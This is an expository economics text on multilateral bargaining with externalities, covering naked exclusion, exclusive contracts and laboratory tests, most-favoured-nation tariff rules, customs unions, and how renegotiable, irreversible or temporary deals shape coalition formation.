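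*Fix the Price or Price the Fix* (2026) uses a legal change in Delaware as a partial substitute for random assignment. The change strengthened the custom of settling a merger's price before its other terms, and contracts became more innovative afterwards. This is evidence that the order of issues affects what two parties write down, but it doesn't show what happens when a buyer changes the order in which it meets several sellers.

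## When a deal between some parties harms the rest

Both landowners could hold out for a price because the developer needed both plots. Schelling's third neighbour cannot do this, because the other two can dig their ditch and flood the lawn without asking. Business deals often affect outsiders too. A company that licenses a patent to one manufacturer hurts that manufacturer's competitors, while a shareholder who sells to a capable new owner helps those who keep their shares.

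Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) covers these cases and several others in one model. A central party, the principal, signs separate contracts with several agents, and each agent's payoff depends on all the contracts. Whether the principal signs the contracts that are best for the group as a whole depends on what happens to an agent who refuses.

### Too many deals or too few

Suppose the principal makes each agent a public offer that the agent can only accept or refuse. It will offer just enough to match what the agent would get by refusing while the others sign. The principal keeps the rest, so

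principal's profit = total gain − the sum of what each agent would get by refusing.

If what each agent gets by refusing were fixed, the principal would do best by making the parties' total payoff as large as possible. But its deals with the other agents can change what a refuser gets. If those deals make refusing worse, each extra one also lets the principal pay every agent less, so it signs too many. If they make refusing better, it signs too few.

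Sometimes parties sign too few deals. For example, a water company wants three farmers to stop spraying their fields. Each farmer who stops loses 4 in crops, saves the company 3 in treatment costs, and gives each of the other two farmers cleaner water worth 1. The net gain from each farmer who stops is therefore 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. But the company would have to pay each farmer at least 4 for something worth 3 to it, so it signs nobody. It can't charge the other farmers for the cleaner water, because they get it whether they sign or not.

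Secret offers cause a different problem. Suppose a supplier can license a technology to one firm, which would then earn 100, or to two competing firms, which would earn 40 each. A firm without a licence earns nothing in any case. With public contracts the supplier sells one licence for 100. If each firm sees only its own offer, though, a firm that has paid 100 has no protection against a second sale to its competitor for 40. It foresees this and won't pay more than 40 itself, so the supplier sells two licences and collects 80. In Segal's terms, public offers go wrong when deals affect those who don't sign, and secret ones when deals affect those who do. (He counts only the gains of the people bargaining. Shoppers would probably prefer two competing firms.)

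### Paying buyers to keep a rival out

The best-known case of too many deals is the exclusive contract, in which a buyer promises not to buy from a seller's rival. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) mentions that the aluminium maker Alcoa got electricity companies to promise not to supply its rivals.

Suppose a seller serves three buyers, and a rival with high fixed costs will enter the market only if at least two of the buyers are free to buy from it. If the rival stays out, the seller gains 7 from each buyer, and each buyer loses 9 through higher prices. A buyer who has signed an exclusive contract with the seller pays the higher price even if the rival enters. The seller and all three buyers would never agree together to keep the rival out, since that would cost the buyers 27 and bring the seller only 21.

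From the 1950s, economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that separate contracts could not keep a rival out either. A buyer would want at least 9 in return for signing, and the seller can offer only 7. This argument is correct if one buyer who hasn't signed is enough to bring the rival in. Rasmusen and colleagues replied that a rival usually needs a minimum number of buyers. In their example, the rival needs 15 of 100 buyers, so 86 signatures keep it out. A buyer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too.

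In that argument, exclusion can depend on buyers expecting each other to accept the deal, because if every buyer expected the others to refuse, all would refuse. A seller that approaches the buyers one at a time, in public, may achieve exclusion without such pessimism. A small table can show the whole game for three buyers.

| Buyer | Signatures so far | If this buyer refuses | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
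| Third | 2 | The rival stays out anyway | 0 |
| Third | 1 | The rival enters | 9 |
| Third | 0 | The rival enters | 9 |
| Second | 1 | The seller pays the third buyer, and the rival stays out | 0 |
| Second | 0 | The rival enters | 9 |
| First | 0 | The seller pays the other two, and the rival stays out | 0 |

The reasoning starts with the third buyer's decision. With two signatures already in place, only one buyer is free and the rival has given up, so the third buyer's signature changes nothing. With one signature in place, the third buyer decides whether the rival enters. The seller is sure of 7 from the buyer who has signed, and the third buyer's signature would raise this to 21, so the seller can pay 9 for it and still gain 5. With no signatures, the third buyer can't keep the rival out alone, and the seller won't pay 9 to gain 7.

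If the first buyer has signed, the second loses 9 whether or not it signs, because the seller will pay the third if the second refuses. The second will therefore sign for nothing or for a token sum. If the first buyer has refused, a refusal by the second brings the rival in, so the seller must pay the second 9 to sign. The seller will do so, because paying 9 each to the second and third buyers comes to 18, which is less than 21.

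The first buyer can work out that refusing would not bring the rival in. The seller would pay the other two buyers instead, and the first buyer would still lose 9. So the first buyer signs for almost nothing, and the second does too. The seller gains 21, while the buyers lose 27 in total. This works only if the seller is willing to pay the 18, though it never has to.

Talking to each other would not be enough to protect the buyers. The first two would each be 9 better off if both refused, but once the first has refused, the seller can offer the second slightly more than 9. The two buyers would need to make a binding promise to each other before the seller arrived. All four parties could also gain by cancelling the contracts later. Gomes, in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, models contracts that the parties can renegotiate in this way.

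The result depends on how much the seller gains from each buyer. If it gained only 5, it could not afford to pay two buyers 9 each, because it would earn only 15 in total. The first buyer could then bring the rival in by refusing, so the seller would have to pay that buyer 9. After that the second would sign for nothing, leaving the seller with 6. At a gain of 4 per buyer the scheme fails, because even with one signature in hand the seller would not pay 9 to raise its earnings from 4 to 12. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston proved the general version in 2000. As Chen and Zápal summarize it in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2022), exclusion fails below one level of profit and costs the seller nothing above a higher one. In between, the seller pays some early buyers in full and the later ones sign for nothing.

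Segal and Whinston corrected the 1991 analysis. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, thanked them and stressed that such exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. They agreed with the Chicago economists that the contracts normally cost too much.

### A contract that depends on everyone's answer

The seller could earn even more with a more elaborate contract. It could ask each buyer to pay it 9 for leaving the market open, and announce that if any buyer refuses, the other two are committed to exclusive contracts. A buyer who refuses loses 9, so paying 9 is no worse. The seller collects 27 instead of 21, while the buyers are as badly off as before. The rival enters, and no surplus is wasted.

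Segal shows that an unrestricted principal would always offer the efficient plan and threaten anyone who rejects it with the harshest available punishment. So a defender of the outcome-level view is right that a rich enough contract achieves the efficient total. But that is little consolation to the buyers, whose payoff depends entirely on the threat.

Such contracts also work badly with many parties. Suppose an offer goes to 10,000 shareholders, and each has a one in a thousand chance of losing the letter. About ten replies will be missing even if everybody wants to accept. A plan that punished every missing reply would almost never go ahead, but under a plan that tolerated some missing replies, one shareholder's refusal would hardly matter. Segal proves that the inefficiency returns if the expected number of lost replies grows without limit as the number of parties grows.

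### When one buyer is much larger

In the three-buyer example, any two signatures are enough. Chen and Zápal find that the advantage of going in sequence can disappear when the buyers differ in size.

In one example, there are two small buyers and one three times as large. If the rival stays out, the seller gains 7 from each small buyer and 21 from the large one, while each small buyer loses 9 and the large one loses 27. The large buyer alone is enough to attract the rival, but the two small ones together are not. If the seller makes all its offers at once, it pays the large buyer 27, gets the small ones for nothing, and keeps 35 − 27 = 8.

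If the seller can approach buyers one at a time, it does better to start with the small ones. Each small buyer knows that if it refuses, the seller will still find it worthwhile to buy out the large one, so each signs for nothing. Once both have signed, the seller already has its 14. Signing the large buyer would then add only 21 and cost 27, so the seller stops there, and the rival enters to serve the large buyer.

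The small buyers have each given up 9 and received nothing in return, and the rival they helped to threaten has entered anyway. Even so, compared with simultaneous offers, the seller is better off (14 instead of 8), no buyer is worse off, and the rival gets to trade. A court that looked only at whether the rival had entered would miss the small buyers' loss.

### Exclusion in the laboratory

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) tested whether sequence matters with 198 students in Copenhagen. Each group had a seller and two buyers, and if one buyer signed an exclusive contract, that was enough to keep a rival seller out. If both buyers refused, they earned 500 points each and the seller earned 50. If at least one signed, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus what it had paid. A buyer therefore needed a payment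 of 335 to make up for the loss of competition. Everyone played twenty rounds, with new partners each time.

| How the seller made offers | Predicted exclusion | Observed exclusion | Average cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 0–100% | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers at once | 100% | 59% | 254 |
| In sequence, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 248 |
| In sequence, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 261 |

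Exclusion was more common when sellers made offers to buyers in sequence, which is consistent with the theory, but the freedom to make different offers had no significant effect by itself. In the sequential games, sellers paid around 250 points in total, whereas the theory allows only 0 or 1. First buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and the average first offer was above 180. Once the first buyer had signed, sellers offered the second about 5 points, as predicted.

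Boone and colleagues compare the first buyers to people in ultimatum games, in which one person proposes a split of some money and the other often rejects a low share out of resentment. Their figures also suggest a less emotional explanation, that turning down 100 points was probably the right choice. After a first buyer refused a public offer, the second signed 51% of the time, so refusing earned the first buyer about 0.49 × 500 + 0.51 × 165 = 329 points on average. To match that, a first buyer who accepted would have needed a payment of 164 on top of the 165 points. With secret first offers, the second buyer signed 43% of the time, and the equivalent payment was 191.

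The threat was weak partly because many sellers offered the second buyer less than 335, and partly because at least a quarter of second buyers refused even when offered more. The backward reasoning in the three-buyer example works only if each person is certain what the next will do, and these buyers had good reason to be uncertain.

Simultaneous offers gave buyers a chance to protect each other. The textbook tactic is to pay one buyer in full and the other nothing, and sellers used it in 27% of their pairs of offers. Sellers who used it averaged 119 points, compared with 183 for sellers who made other offers and left both buyers uncertain.

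The effect of sequence is firmer in some designs than in others. In earlier sessions, where people first played the version with equal offers and then one of the others, sequence raised exclusion only when the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suspect that buyers who had got used to good results were harder to divide.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, had already studied offers made to two buyers at once, and varied whether the buyers could exchange messages. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, messages made the offers more generous and exclusion of the seller's rival less likely. When the buyers could exchange messages, sellers excluded the rival more often if they could make different offers to each buyer. Some buyers received their offers from a computer that repeated the pattern of earlier human sellers. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical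 Restraints and Antitrust*, reports that buyers signed more readily when a person had made the offer, perhaps because they wanted to return a favour. In these games, the rival appeared only in the payoff table. In a later experiment by Landeo and Spier, a fourth participant played the rival, and exclusion became less likely when that person could write to the buyers.

Boone and colleagues think competition authorities should be on high alert when a dominant company staggers its exclusive contracts over time. They see no honest business reason for doing so. That seems too strong, since a firm's contracts may come up for renewal at different dates, and Chen and Zápal show with their large buyer that contracting in sequence can let a rival in.

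### Tariff cuts and outsiders

When two countries cut tariffs for each other, they can hurt a third country by putting its exporters at a disadvantage. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, addresses this with its most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a country that lowers a tariff for one member to lower it for all members.

Suppose country A is considering cutting its steel tariff and counts the cut as a loss of 6. Countries B and C both export steel, and B could compensate A by cutting one of its own tariffs.

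| A's cut applies to | A | B | C | A and B together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −6 | 8 | −5 | 2 | −3 |
| Everyone | −6 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Without the rule, A and B make a deal that leaves the three countries worse off by 3 overall. With it, they turn down a cut that would bring a gain of 4, because C would benefit without giving anything in return. Under the rule, deals benefit outsiders instead of harming them, so countries make too few deals rather than too many. Critics have long complained about having too few, but whether that is worse than having too many depends on how large the loss is in each case.

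If C also offers A something, the cut goes ahead. In *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2020) looked for this kind of connection in declassified GATT records from the Torquay Round of 1950–51. The governments negotiated in pairs, but the bargains had an important multilateral element, and the records show little sign of strategic behaviour. The economists argue that the talks succeeded partly because countries did not insist on an exact balance within each pair.

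*Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations* (2021) estimates a model of the Uruguay Round from 1990 trade flows and the tariffs that countries agreed to. It then simulates the same talks without the most-favoured-nation rule. In the simulation, the round's gains in world income disappear, and income ends slightly below its 1990 level. By this estimate, the harm from discriminatory deals is the much larger problem.

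The simulation relies on an assumption that economists call "Nash-in-Nash". Each pair divides its gain by Nash's rule and assumes that every other pair's deal will stand, even if its own talks fail. This makes simultaneous negotiations solvable, but it can give misleading results, as in the example of the two plots of land. The developer and the first owner assume that the developer is buying the second plot, so their own deal adds the full 100 and they agree on a price of 50. The developer and the second owner agree on 50 for the same reason. The developer therefore pays 100 for land worth 100, and with three plots it would pay 150.

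The assumption is safer when each deal is worth about the same whatever happens to the others. Tariff cuts on many separate products probably fit this condition better than plots in a single project. But if one pair's failure would lead others to reopen their terms, the model's fallback for that pair is wrong. The Torquay records suggest that governments paid attention to the wider set of talks.

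### Two-country deals on the way to a global one

GATT makes an exception to the most-favoured-nation rule for customs unions, whose members share a common external tariff, and for free trade areas, whose members each set their own. In *Preferential Trading Arrangements as Strategic Positioning*, Seidmann (2004) asks when countries will use this exception if free trade among all of them would be best.

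His model has three identical countries that can pay each other and go on negotiating after a deal. Each gets 0 with no agreement and 1 under global free trade. If two form a customs union, each member gets v and the outsider w until all three reach a deal. Very patient countries will split the further gain equally, so each member ends up with

v + (3 − 2v − w)/3 = 1 + (v − w)/3.

This is more than 1 whenever v is greater than w.

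| Effect of the customs union | Member, at first | Outsider, at first | Member, in the end | Outsider, in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps members, hurts the outsider | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Hurts everyone, the outsider most | −0.1 | −0.7 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Helps everyone, the outsider most | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.27 |

In the second row, two countries form a union that makes them both poorer, because it makes the third country poorer still and raises what joining will later cost that country. In the third row, no country wants to go first, and they all sign a global agreement immediately. The countries reach free trade in every case, so the two-country deal only causes some delay and changes each country's share.

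Free trade areas weaken the motive. A member can sign a second agreement with the outsider without asking its partner, and become the hub between two countries that still have tariffs against each other. If the hub gains the most, competition to become the hub can eliminate the advantage of forming the first pair.

Seidmann uses the model to explain a change in trade talks. Until the early 1980s most progress came through GATT rounds, and the United States refused to negotiate bilaterally. It dropped that policy in 1982, and bilateral agreements became more important. In the model, when v is greater than w and all three countries are open to a two-country deal, anyone who proposes a global agreement has to compensate each country for giving up its chance to be in the first pair. If one country has bound itself never to sign a two-country deal, only the other two need compensation, and a global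 proposal becomes worth making. Any of the three could play this part, so the explanation doesn't depend on American size or generosity. However, the evidence for it is a single historical change, which happened when much else about world trade was changing too.

In Seidmann's model, countries always reach free trade because it gives the largest total payoff and they can pay each other to accept it. Real trade agreements seldom include cash, although he points out that concessions on other subjects, or a slower timetable for one side's cuts, can serve a similar purpose. In *Negotiating Free Trade*, Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007) let a leading country choose whether to approach the others one by one or all together, and they allow for governments that want protection for political reasons. If that motive is strong enough, the world never reaches free trade. In some of their other cases,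 it reaches free trade only if countries may form smaller agreements first, and in others only if the rules forbid such agreements.

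## What changes when deals can be reopened

In Seidmann's model, two countries that have formed a customs union can keep bargaining and let the third country in. If they could not reopen their union, the third country would stay outside permanently.

Ray and Vohra distinguish three rules for what happens to a deal after the parties sign it. An irreversible deal can never change, and its signatories take no further part in the talks. A renegotiable deal stays in force until all its signatories agree to change it. A temporary deal expires after a set time, and then everyone is free again. In the clinic example, the village's finished repair work is irreversible, while an exchanged contract for a house is renegotiable. The WTO's fisheries agreement, which lapses in 2029 unless members adopt wider rules, could prove temporary.

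Renegotiable deals need a rule about who must consent to a change. Under Ray and Vohra's rule, a party can veto any change in its own group's membership or in how the group divides its earnings, but not a deal between other parties, even if that deal hurts it.

### A pair first, then the third party

Suppose any two of A, B and C can make 1 together, all three can make 1.2, and each makes nothing alone. No deal affects anyone outside it. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one, and all three are patient.

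If deals are irreversible, A will not propose the three-way deal. B or C could refuse it, sign with the other and keep about half of the 1 that a pair earns. A would have to offer each of them about 0.5, leaving 0.2 for itself. If A instead proposes a two-way deal to B, it gives B 0.5 and keeps 0.5. C then gets nothing, and the extra 0.2 that the three-way deal would have earned is lost.

Ray and Vohra prove a general version for games without externalities. If deals are irreversible and the parties are very patient, they can all sign together at the start regardless of who proposes first only if no smaller group makes more per member. Here a pair makes 0.5 per member and all three together make 0.4 per member, so this condition fails.

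If deals can be renegotiated, A and B still sign first, but they can keep negotiating with C. Previously, C could respond to a poor offer by luring A or B into a two-party deal. Now neither A nor B can leave their deal without the other's consent, so if C refuses an offer, C still has nothing and the other two still have 0.5 each. The three can therefore bargain over the extra 0.2 without putting the first deal at risk. If they split it equally, A and B end up with about 0.567 each and C with about 0.067.

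| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Renegotiable, at first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Renegotiable, in the end | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.067 | 1.2 |

The parties can't skip the first step. Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, show that a deal among all parties cannot form in one step if the core is empty, whether or not deals are reversible. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by itself. It is empty in this example because each pair would need at least 1, so the three pairs together would need at least 3. That sum counts every party twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, and the parties have only 1.2.

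Seidmann and Winter also show that parties who can renegotiate always end up in one deal that includes everybody, whereas parties whose deals are irreversible may stop at a smaller one. The result covers games without externalities in which the parties can divide payoffs freely and groups lose nothing by merging. It also assumes that strategies depend only on the deals in force, not on how the parties reached them.

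When deals can be reopened, the order of signing no longer affects the final total, but it still affects how the total is divided. The total ends at 1.2, and the only waste is the time spent at 1. Here C gets 0.067 rather than 0.567 because A and B happened to sign first. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (Ray 2007) gives a version with an employer, who is essential to any business, and two equally productive workers. The first worker to sign ends up with about as much as the employer, and the second gets less.

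### Getting stuck without externalities

Renegotiation can still stall if parties' strategies depend on the past. Suppose A and B have a deal worth 1 to the pair, C and D have another like it, and all four together could make 3, which is 1 more than the two deals produce. If everyone expects that whoever refuses a four-way proposal will get the whole extra 1, someone will refuse every proposal, and nobody gains by making one. The same kind of expectation could support any division of a cake among three patient parties.

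Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, study deals that can change only with the full consent of their signatories. They prove that without externalities the parties eventually settle on an efficient result, even if their strategies depend on the past. As Ray explains, the proof of efficiency needs a mild assumption about motives. The parties must be "benign", meaning that each prefers a result that is better for others if it costs that party nothing. (The version in Ray's book also assumes a finite number of possible results and no deliberate randomising.)

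In the four-party example, a benign A would propose the four-way deal even if it expected a refusal, because its deal with B guarantees its present payoff and the party that refuses would gain. So the four can't stay at a total of 2 forever. Assuming that parties are benign would not help if deals were irreversible, because a proposer who met a refusal could end up worse off. Ray cites experiments in which people gave up some of their own money to raise the total, which is more generous than the theorem requires.

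Laboratory experiments can test whether people admit the third party, and on what terms. In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger had people play a three-player game with an empty core under the irreversible rule. A randomly chosen proposer picked either a pair or a three-way deal and suggested a division, and the first accepted proposal ended the game. A second version that let a pair reopen its deal would test the theory directly.

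*The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) proposed another way to build a coalition in steps, in which one player accepts another as its agent. *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues) studied that method in laboratory experiments.

The 0.067 for C is probably a poor forecast of what real people would accept. In the Copenhagen experiment on exclusive contracts, first buyers almost never took a token payment, even though the theory predicted they would. A third party who sees the other two keep more than half each may well turn down a small share and leave the three with a total of 1.

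### A public good under three rules

Externalities make the choice of rule matter more. Suppose three towns can clean up a lake they share, but for now can't pay each other. If all three take part, each gains 12. If one stays out, it gains 16 from the cleanup the other two pay for, and they gain 7 each. If there is no agreement, each gains 6. These numbers are from Ray and Vohra.

When deals are irreversible, the first town to move declares that it will stay out for good. The other two then work together because they get 7 each that way and only 6 each if they give up. The three towns collect 30 a round in total instead of 36.

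If deals can be renegotiated, the pair can do better by dissolving its deal, which leaves each of the three towns with 6, and then inviting the third town into a deal worth 12 each. Each member of the pair gives up 1 for one round and gains 5 in every later round. The third town accepts because 12 is better than 6, and from then on no town can leave without the others' consent. A patient town that expects this response has no reason to stay out.

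If the towns can pay each other, they may also reach 36 another way. Suppose the third town can commit to staying out for so long that the other two would lose too much by dissolving their deal and waiting. They can instead pay it to join, which raises the total from 30 to 36. If the three split the extra 6 equally, the third town ends up with 18 and the other two with 9 each, whereas an equal split of the total would give each town 12.

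With temporary deals that last one round, any town can leave the three-way deal when it expires. It then gets 16 while the other two work together, 6 after they give up, and 12 once all three have signed again. If a gain next round is worth d times the same gain today, the town compares two rounds:

leave: 16 + 6d, stay: 12 + 12d.

Staying is better if d is greater than 2/3, so sufficiently patient towns renew the deal every time.

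Ray and Vohra then raise the lone town's gain from 16 to 19, which makes leaving worth 19 + 6d. Staying would be better only if 6d were greater than 7, which is impossible because d is less than 1. However patient the towns are, one of them leaves, the other two give up, all three sign again, and another town leaves. The average gain per town is 12 when all three have signed, 11 after one leaves (the average of 19, 7 and 7), and 6 after the other two give up, or 9.67 a round over the full cycle.

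| Rule, without side payments | Lone town gets 16 | Lone town gets 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 16, 7 and 7 | 19, 7 and 7 |
| Renegotiable | 12 each | 12 each |
| Temporary, patient towns | 12 each | Endless cycle, average 9.67 each |

In the second column, temporary deals produce a lower total than irreversible ones. Irreversible deals leave the towns with 19, 7 and 7, an average of 11, although two of the towns would prefer the cycle. This is a fair argument for binding promises that outlast one round, but they need not be permanent, because a deal that all three towns can reopen together does better than either a temporary or an irreversible one.

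How much the order of moves matters also depends on the rule. When deals are irreversible, the first town to move gets the good position permanently. When deals are renegotiable and payments are impossible, it gains nothing lasting. When deals are temporary and the lone town gets 19, its advantage lasts one round and then passes to the next town to leave.

### A partnership that one party won't end

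The two towns were willing to dissolve their deal because they expected to end up better off. In Ray and Vohra's "failed partnership" example, one signatory expects to end up worse off. The example involves three firms, and a partnership of all three would not work.

| Partnership in force | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| A and C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
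| B and C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A and B became partners some time ago, and the partnership has disappointed them. If they dissolved it, they and a third firm, C, would all immediately be better off. B wants to dissolve it, but A refuses, because B and C would then become partners and leave A with nothing.

If B and C sign one round after the break-up, A gets 6 once by agreeing and 5 in every round by refusing. Refusing is better for A if it values a payoff next round at more than a sixth of the same payoff today, so only an extremely impatient A would agree. Hyndman and Ray's result for games without externalities does not apply here, because the deal between B and C would harm A.

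B and C could promise A never to become partners, and all three would then get 6. Contracts that stop a departing executive from joining a rival are similar, and can make a company willing to let the executive leave. Ray doubts that A could enforce such a promise after giving up its own contract with B, since B and C would need only each other's consent to sign a new deal.

A side payment works better. With d = 0.9, an income of 5 in every round is worth 50 today, so A will release B for any lump sum above 50. Moving from the old partnership to the new one is worth 50 to B and 100 to C, so if they pay A 80 between them, all three are better off. The required sum grows with patience. With d = 0.99, A needs more than 500, which is a hundred rounds of its income in advance, and firms that can't borrow that much will stay in the old partnership.

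Without such payments, the failed partnership is a strong case of path dependence. The total is 10 because A and B signed first, and only A gains from that order. If B and C had signed first, they would have stayed together and the total would have been 20.

### Four parties with no good starting point

Hyndman and Ray show that a group of three parties can generally avoid this trap by starting somewhere else. Ray's statement of the theorem assumes very patient parties, a finite number of possible results and some room to shift payoffs within a group. Under these conditions, there is at least one starting point from which at least one equilibrium leads to an efficient result.

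With four parties, even that can fail. In Hyndman and Ray's example, A's payoff always equals B's, and C's always equals D's.

| Deals in force | A and B, each | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| C with D | 0 | 10 |
| A with B, and C with D | 2 | 2 |
| A with B | 4 | 4 |

Suppose A, B, C and D start with no deals and get 5 each. C and D sign a deal to get 10 each, which leaves A and B with 0. A and B respond with their own deal, which raises them to 2 and brings C and D down to 2. C and D would now do better without their deal, so they dissolve it, and everyone gets 4. If A and B then ended their deal too, all four would be back at 5.

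A and B keep their deal because they expect to lose more than they gain by ending it. In Ray's version, each party is equally likely to make the next proposal. If A and B dissolve their deal, each gains 1 for one round. The next proposer is then C or D with probability 1/2, in which case A and B spend an average of two rounds at 0 and one at 2 before returning to 4. Each then loses 10 compared with staying at 4. On average, ending the deal therefore changes A's payoff by 1 − 5 = −4, if we ignore discounting.

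In this equilibrium the parties end at 4 each wherever they begin. Ray describes a second equilibrium, also inefficient, in which they never settle. So the absence of path dependence does not guarantee an efficient outcome.

The result assumes that the parties' strategies depend only on the deals in force. If the parties can also respond to past conduct, they can stay at 5 each, because C and D will not break away if they expect that to leave everyone with 4.

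A supporter of outcome-level bargaining would suggest that all four parties instead sign a contract not to make smaller deals. Ray and Vohra report that if the full group can always match any other result in this way, and payoffs within it are flexible enough, renegotiation leads to efficiency even with externalities. Nobody can then leave the good result without everyone's consent. The four parties get stuck because no agreement binds them to having no deals, so C and D can end that situation by themselves.

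### Side payments as ransom

Payments let the three firms leave the failed partnership, but the prospect of a payment can also lead firms to form a bad one. Suppose any two of three firms get 5 each as partners while the third gets nothing, and each gets 6 if they all stay apart. Without up-front payments, no firms would form a partnership.

With up-front payments, A and B may form the partnership to make C pay them to end it. Suppose everyone expects the three to stay apart once C has paid. Ending the partnership raises the total from 10 to 18. If the three split the gain of 8 equally, A and B end up with 7.67 each and C with 2.67. A and B will therefore form the partnership, since each would get only 6 without it. The calculation is the same as for Seidmann's customs union that makes its own members poorer.

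Unlike Seidmann's countries, these firms do not finish with a global agreement. After C pays, no contract binds anyone, so any two firms can form a new partnership and demand another payment. The firms therefore cannot expect to stay apart. Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, analyse this kind of ransom in general. In the example with three firms, Ray shows that every equilibrium is inefficient from every starting point if strategies depend only on the current situation and each firm is equally likely to propose. The problem would disappear if C could buy a lasting promise from the other two.

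Gomes and Jehiel find the same behaviour in a legislature. Three legislators decide by majority and can give each other money or favours. One policy is worth 1.6 to each of them. Each of the other three policies gives one legislator 1.5, another 1 and the third nothing. Impatient legislators pass the first policy and keep it. More patient legislators, with d = 0.9, rotate among the other three forever and never pass the first, which they all prefer.

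Two legislators abandon the best policy because they lose only 0.7 between them each round and expect to recover more from the third, who then has nothing. Requiring unanimity to leave the best policy would keep it in place.

In another example, even an intermediary with no stake in the result can make money. One party fears that the other two will pair up against it, so it pays the intermediary to propose a different pair first.

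### When the starting point stops mattering

Gomes and Jehiel prove that if the parties are patient enough, the starting point has no effect on the long-run result, which may be one arrangement or a cycle among several. The theorem assumes unlimited side payments, a finite number of possible situations, and strategies that depend only on the current situation. It also assumes that parties can commit to an immediate change but can't sign long-term contracts. The theorem can fail when payoffs happen to balance exactly.

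The reasoning is close to the Coase argument. If the parties could settle permanently in either of two arrangements, both must have almost the same total payoff, or someone would arrange a move to the one with the higher total. Two separate arrangements would have exactly equal totals only by coincidence, and a small change in the payoffs would make them unequal.

Patience is essential because the benefit of moving comes later. Gomes and Jehiel give an example in which a policy worth 1 to each of three legislators can be adopted or dropped only by unanimous vote. The alternatives are the same three policies as before, which have a total value of 2.5 and need only a majority vote. If d is below 0.75, legislators who start with the unanimous policy keep it, and those who start with any of the alternatives never reach it.

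This theorem is the most serious challenge to path dependence among results that allow binding steps, but it concerns where the parties end up, not how much each has collected along the way. In the failed partnership with unlimited payments, B and C end up together whatever happened first. The first deal still matters a great deal to A, which has collected more than 50 (at d = 0.9) if it started as B's partner, and nothing if B and C had already signed.

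The common long-run result can also be bad. In Gomes and Jehiel's example, an asset is worth 7 to A, 6 to B and 7 to C, but B loses 3 if C owns it. The total value is highest if A owns it. If B owns it, B refuses to sell to A, even though they can pay each other, because A would then sell it to C.

Gomes and Jehiel show that patient parties reach efficiency if there is an efficient arrangement that no group can leave, in one step or several, in a way that harms someone whose consent it didn't need. If no such arrangement exists, the parties will fail to reach efficiency for at least some ways of choosing who proposes. The partnership of B and C meets the condition because A can only gain if they separate. Three separate firms don't meet it if any two can make a deal that harms the third.

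*Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004) makes a similar distinction for parties that can also leave the talks. An efficient equilibrium exists for very patient parties if what a party gets by leaving does not depend on what the others do. If it does depend on what they do, every equilibrium of this kind may be inefficient.

Gomes and Jehiel conclude that reformers should pay more attention to the rules for changing an arrangement than to where the parties start. That advice suits a legislature whose members bargain for years and can trade favours freely, but it is much less suited to the developer and the two landowners, because the developer cannot recover money already paid for a plot and the parties may meet only once.

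## Do small binding steps build cooperation?

The rules for reopening a deal matter only if someone enforces the deal until the parties change it. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) builds on Schelling's 1960 example of two parties with no such enforcer. Each agrees to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If one pays first, the other may cheat, so neither pays. Schelling proposed dividing the million into many small gifts, so that "each can try the other's good faith for a small price".

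Every gift is binding once someone has made it, but nothing binds either party to make the next one.

### One exchange in many steps

Suppose A and B can each do up to 100 hours of work for the other. For each hour, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 2, so a full exchange leaves each with a net gain of 100. They work at the same time, and if either does less than agreed, the exchange ends.

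If the two parties try to exchange all 100 hours at once, a party who does nothing while the other works gains 200 instead of 100. Both can see this, so neither works.

If the parties proceed in steps, one that cheats avoids only its work in the current step but loses the gain of 1 per hour on all later steps. Without discounting, a step is therefore safe only if it is no larger than all the remaining steps combined. The largest safe first step is 50 hours, because 50 hours remain after it. The next is 25, then 12.5, and so on.

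If an hour is worth only 1.5 to the receiver, the gain per hour falls to 0.5, and a step can be at most half as large as what remains after it.

| Step | Hours each gives, value 2 | Still to come | Hours each gives, value 1.5 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 19.8 |

The steps have to shrink because the parties have less to lose as the exchange goes on. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, prove the general version for two identical parties who move at the same time. If each hour is a loss of 1 to the party who gives it and a gain of v to the party who receives it, and d again measures the parties' patience, the best schedule makes each step 1/(d × v) times the one before. With v = 2 and d = 0.9, the steps are 44.4, 24.7, 13.7 and so on.

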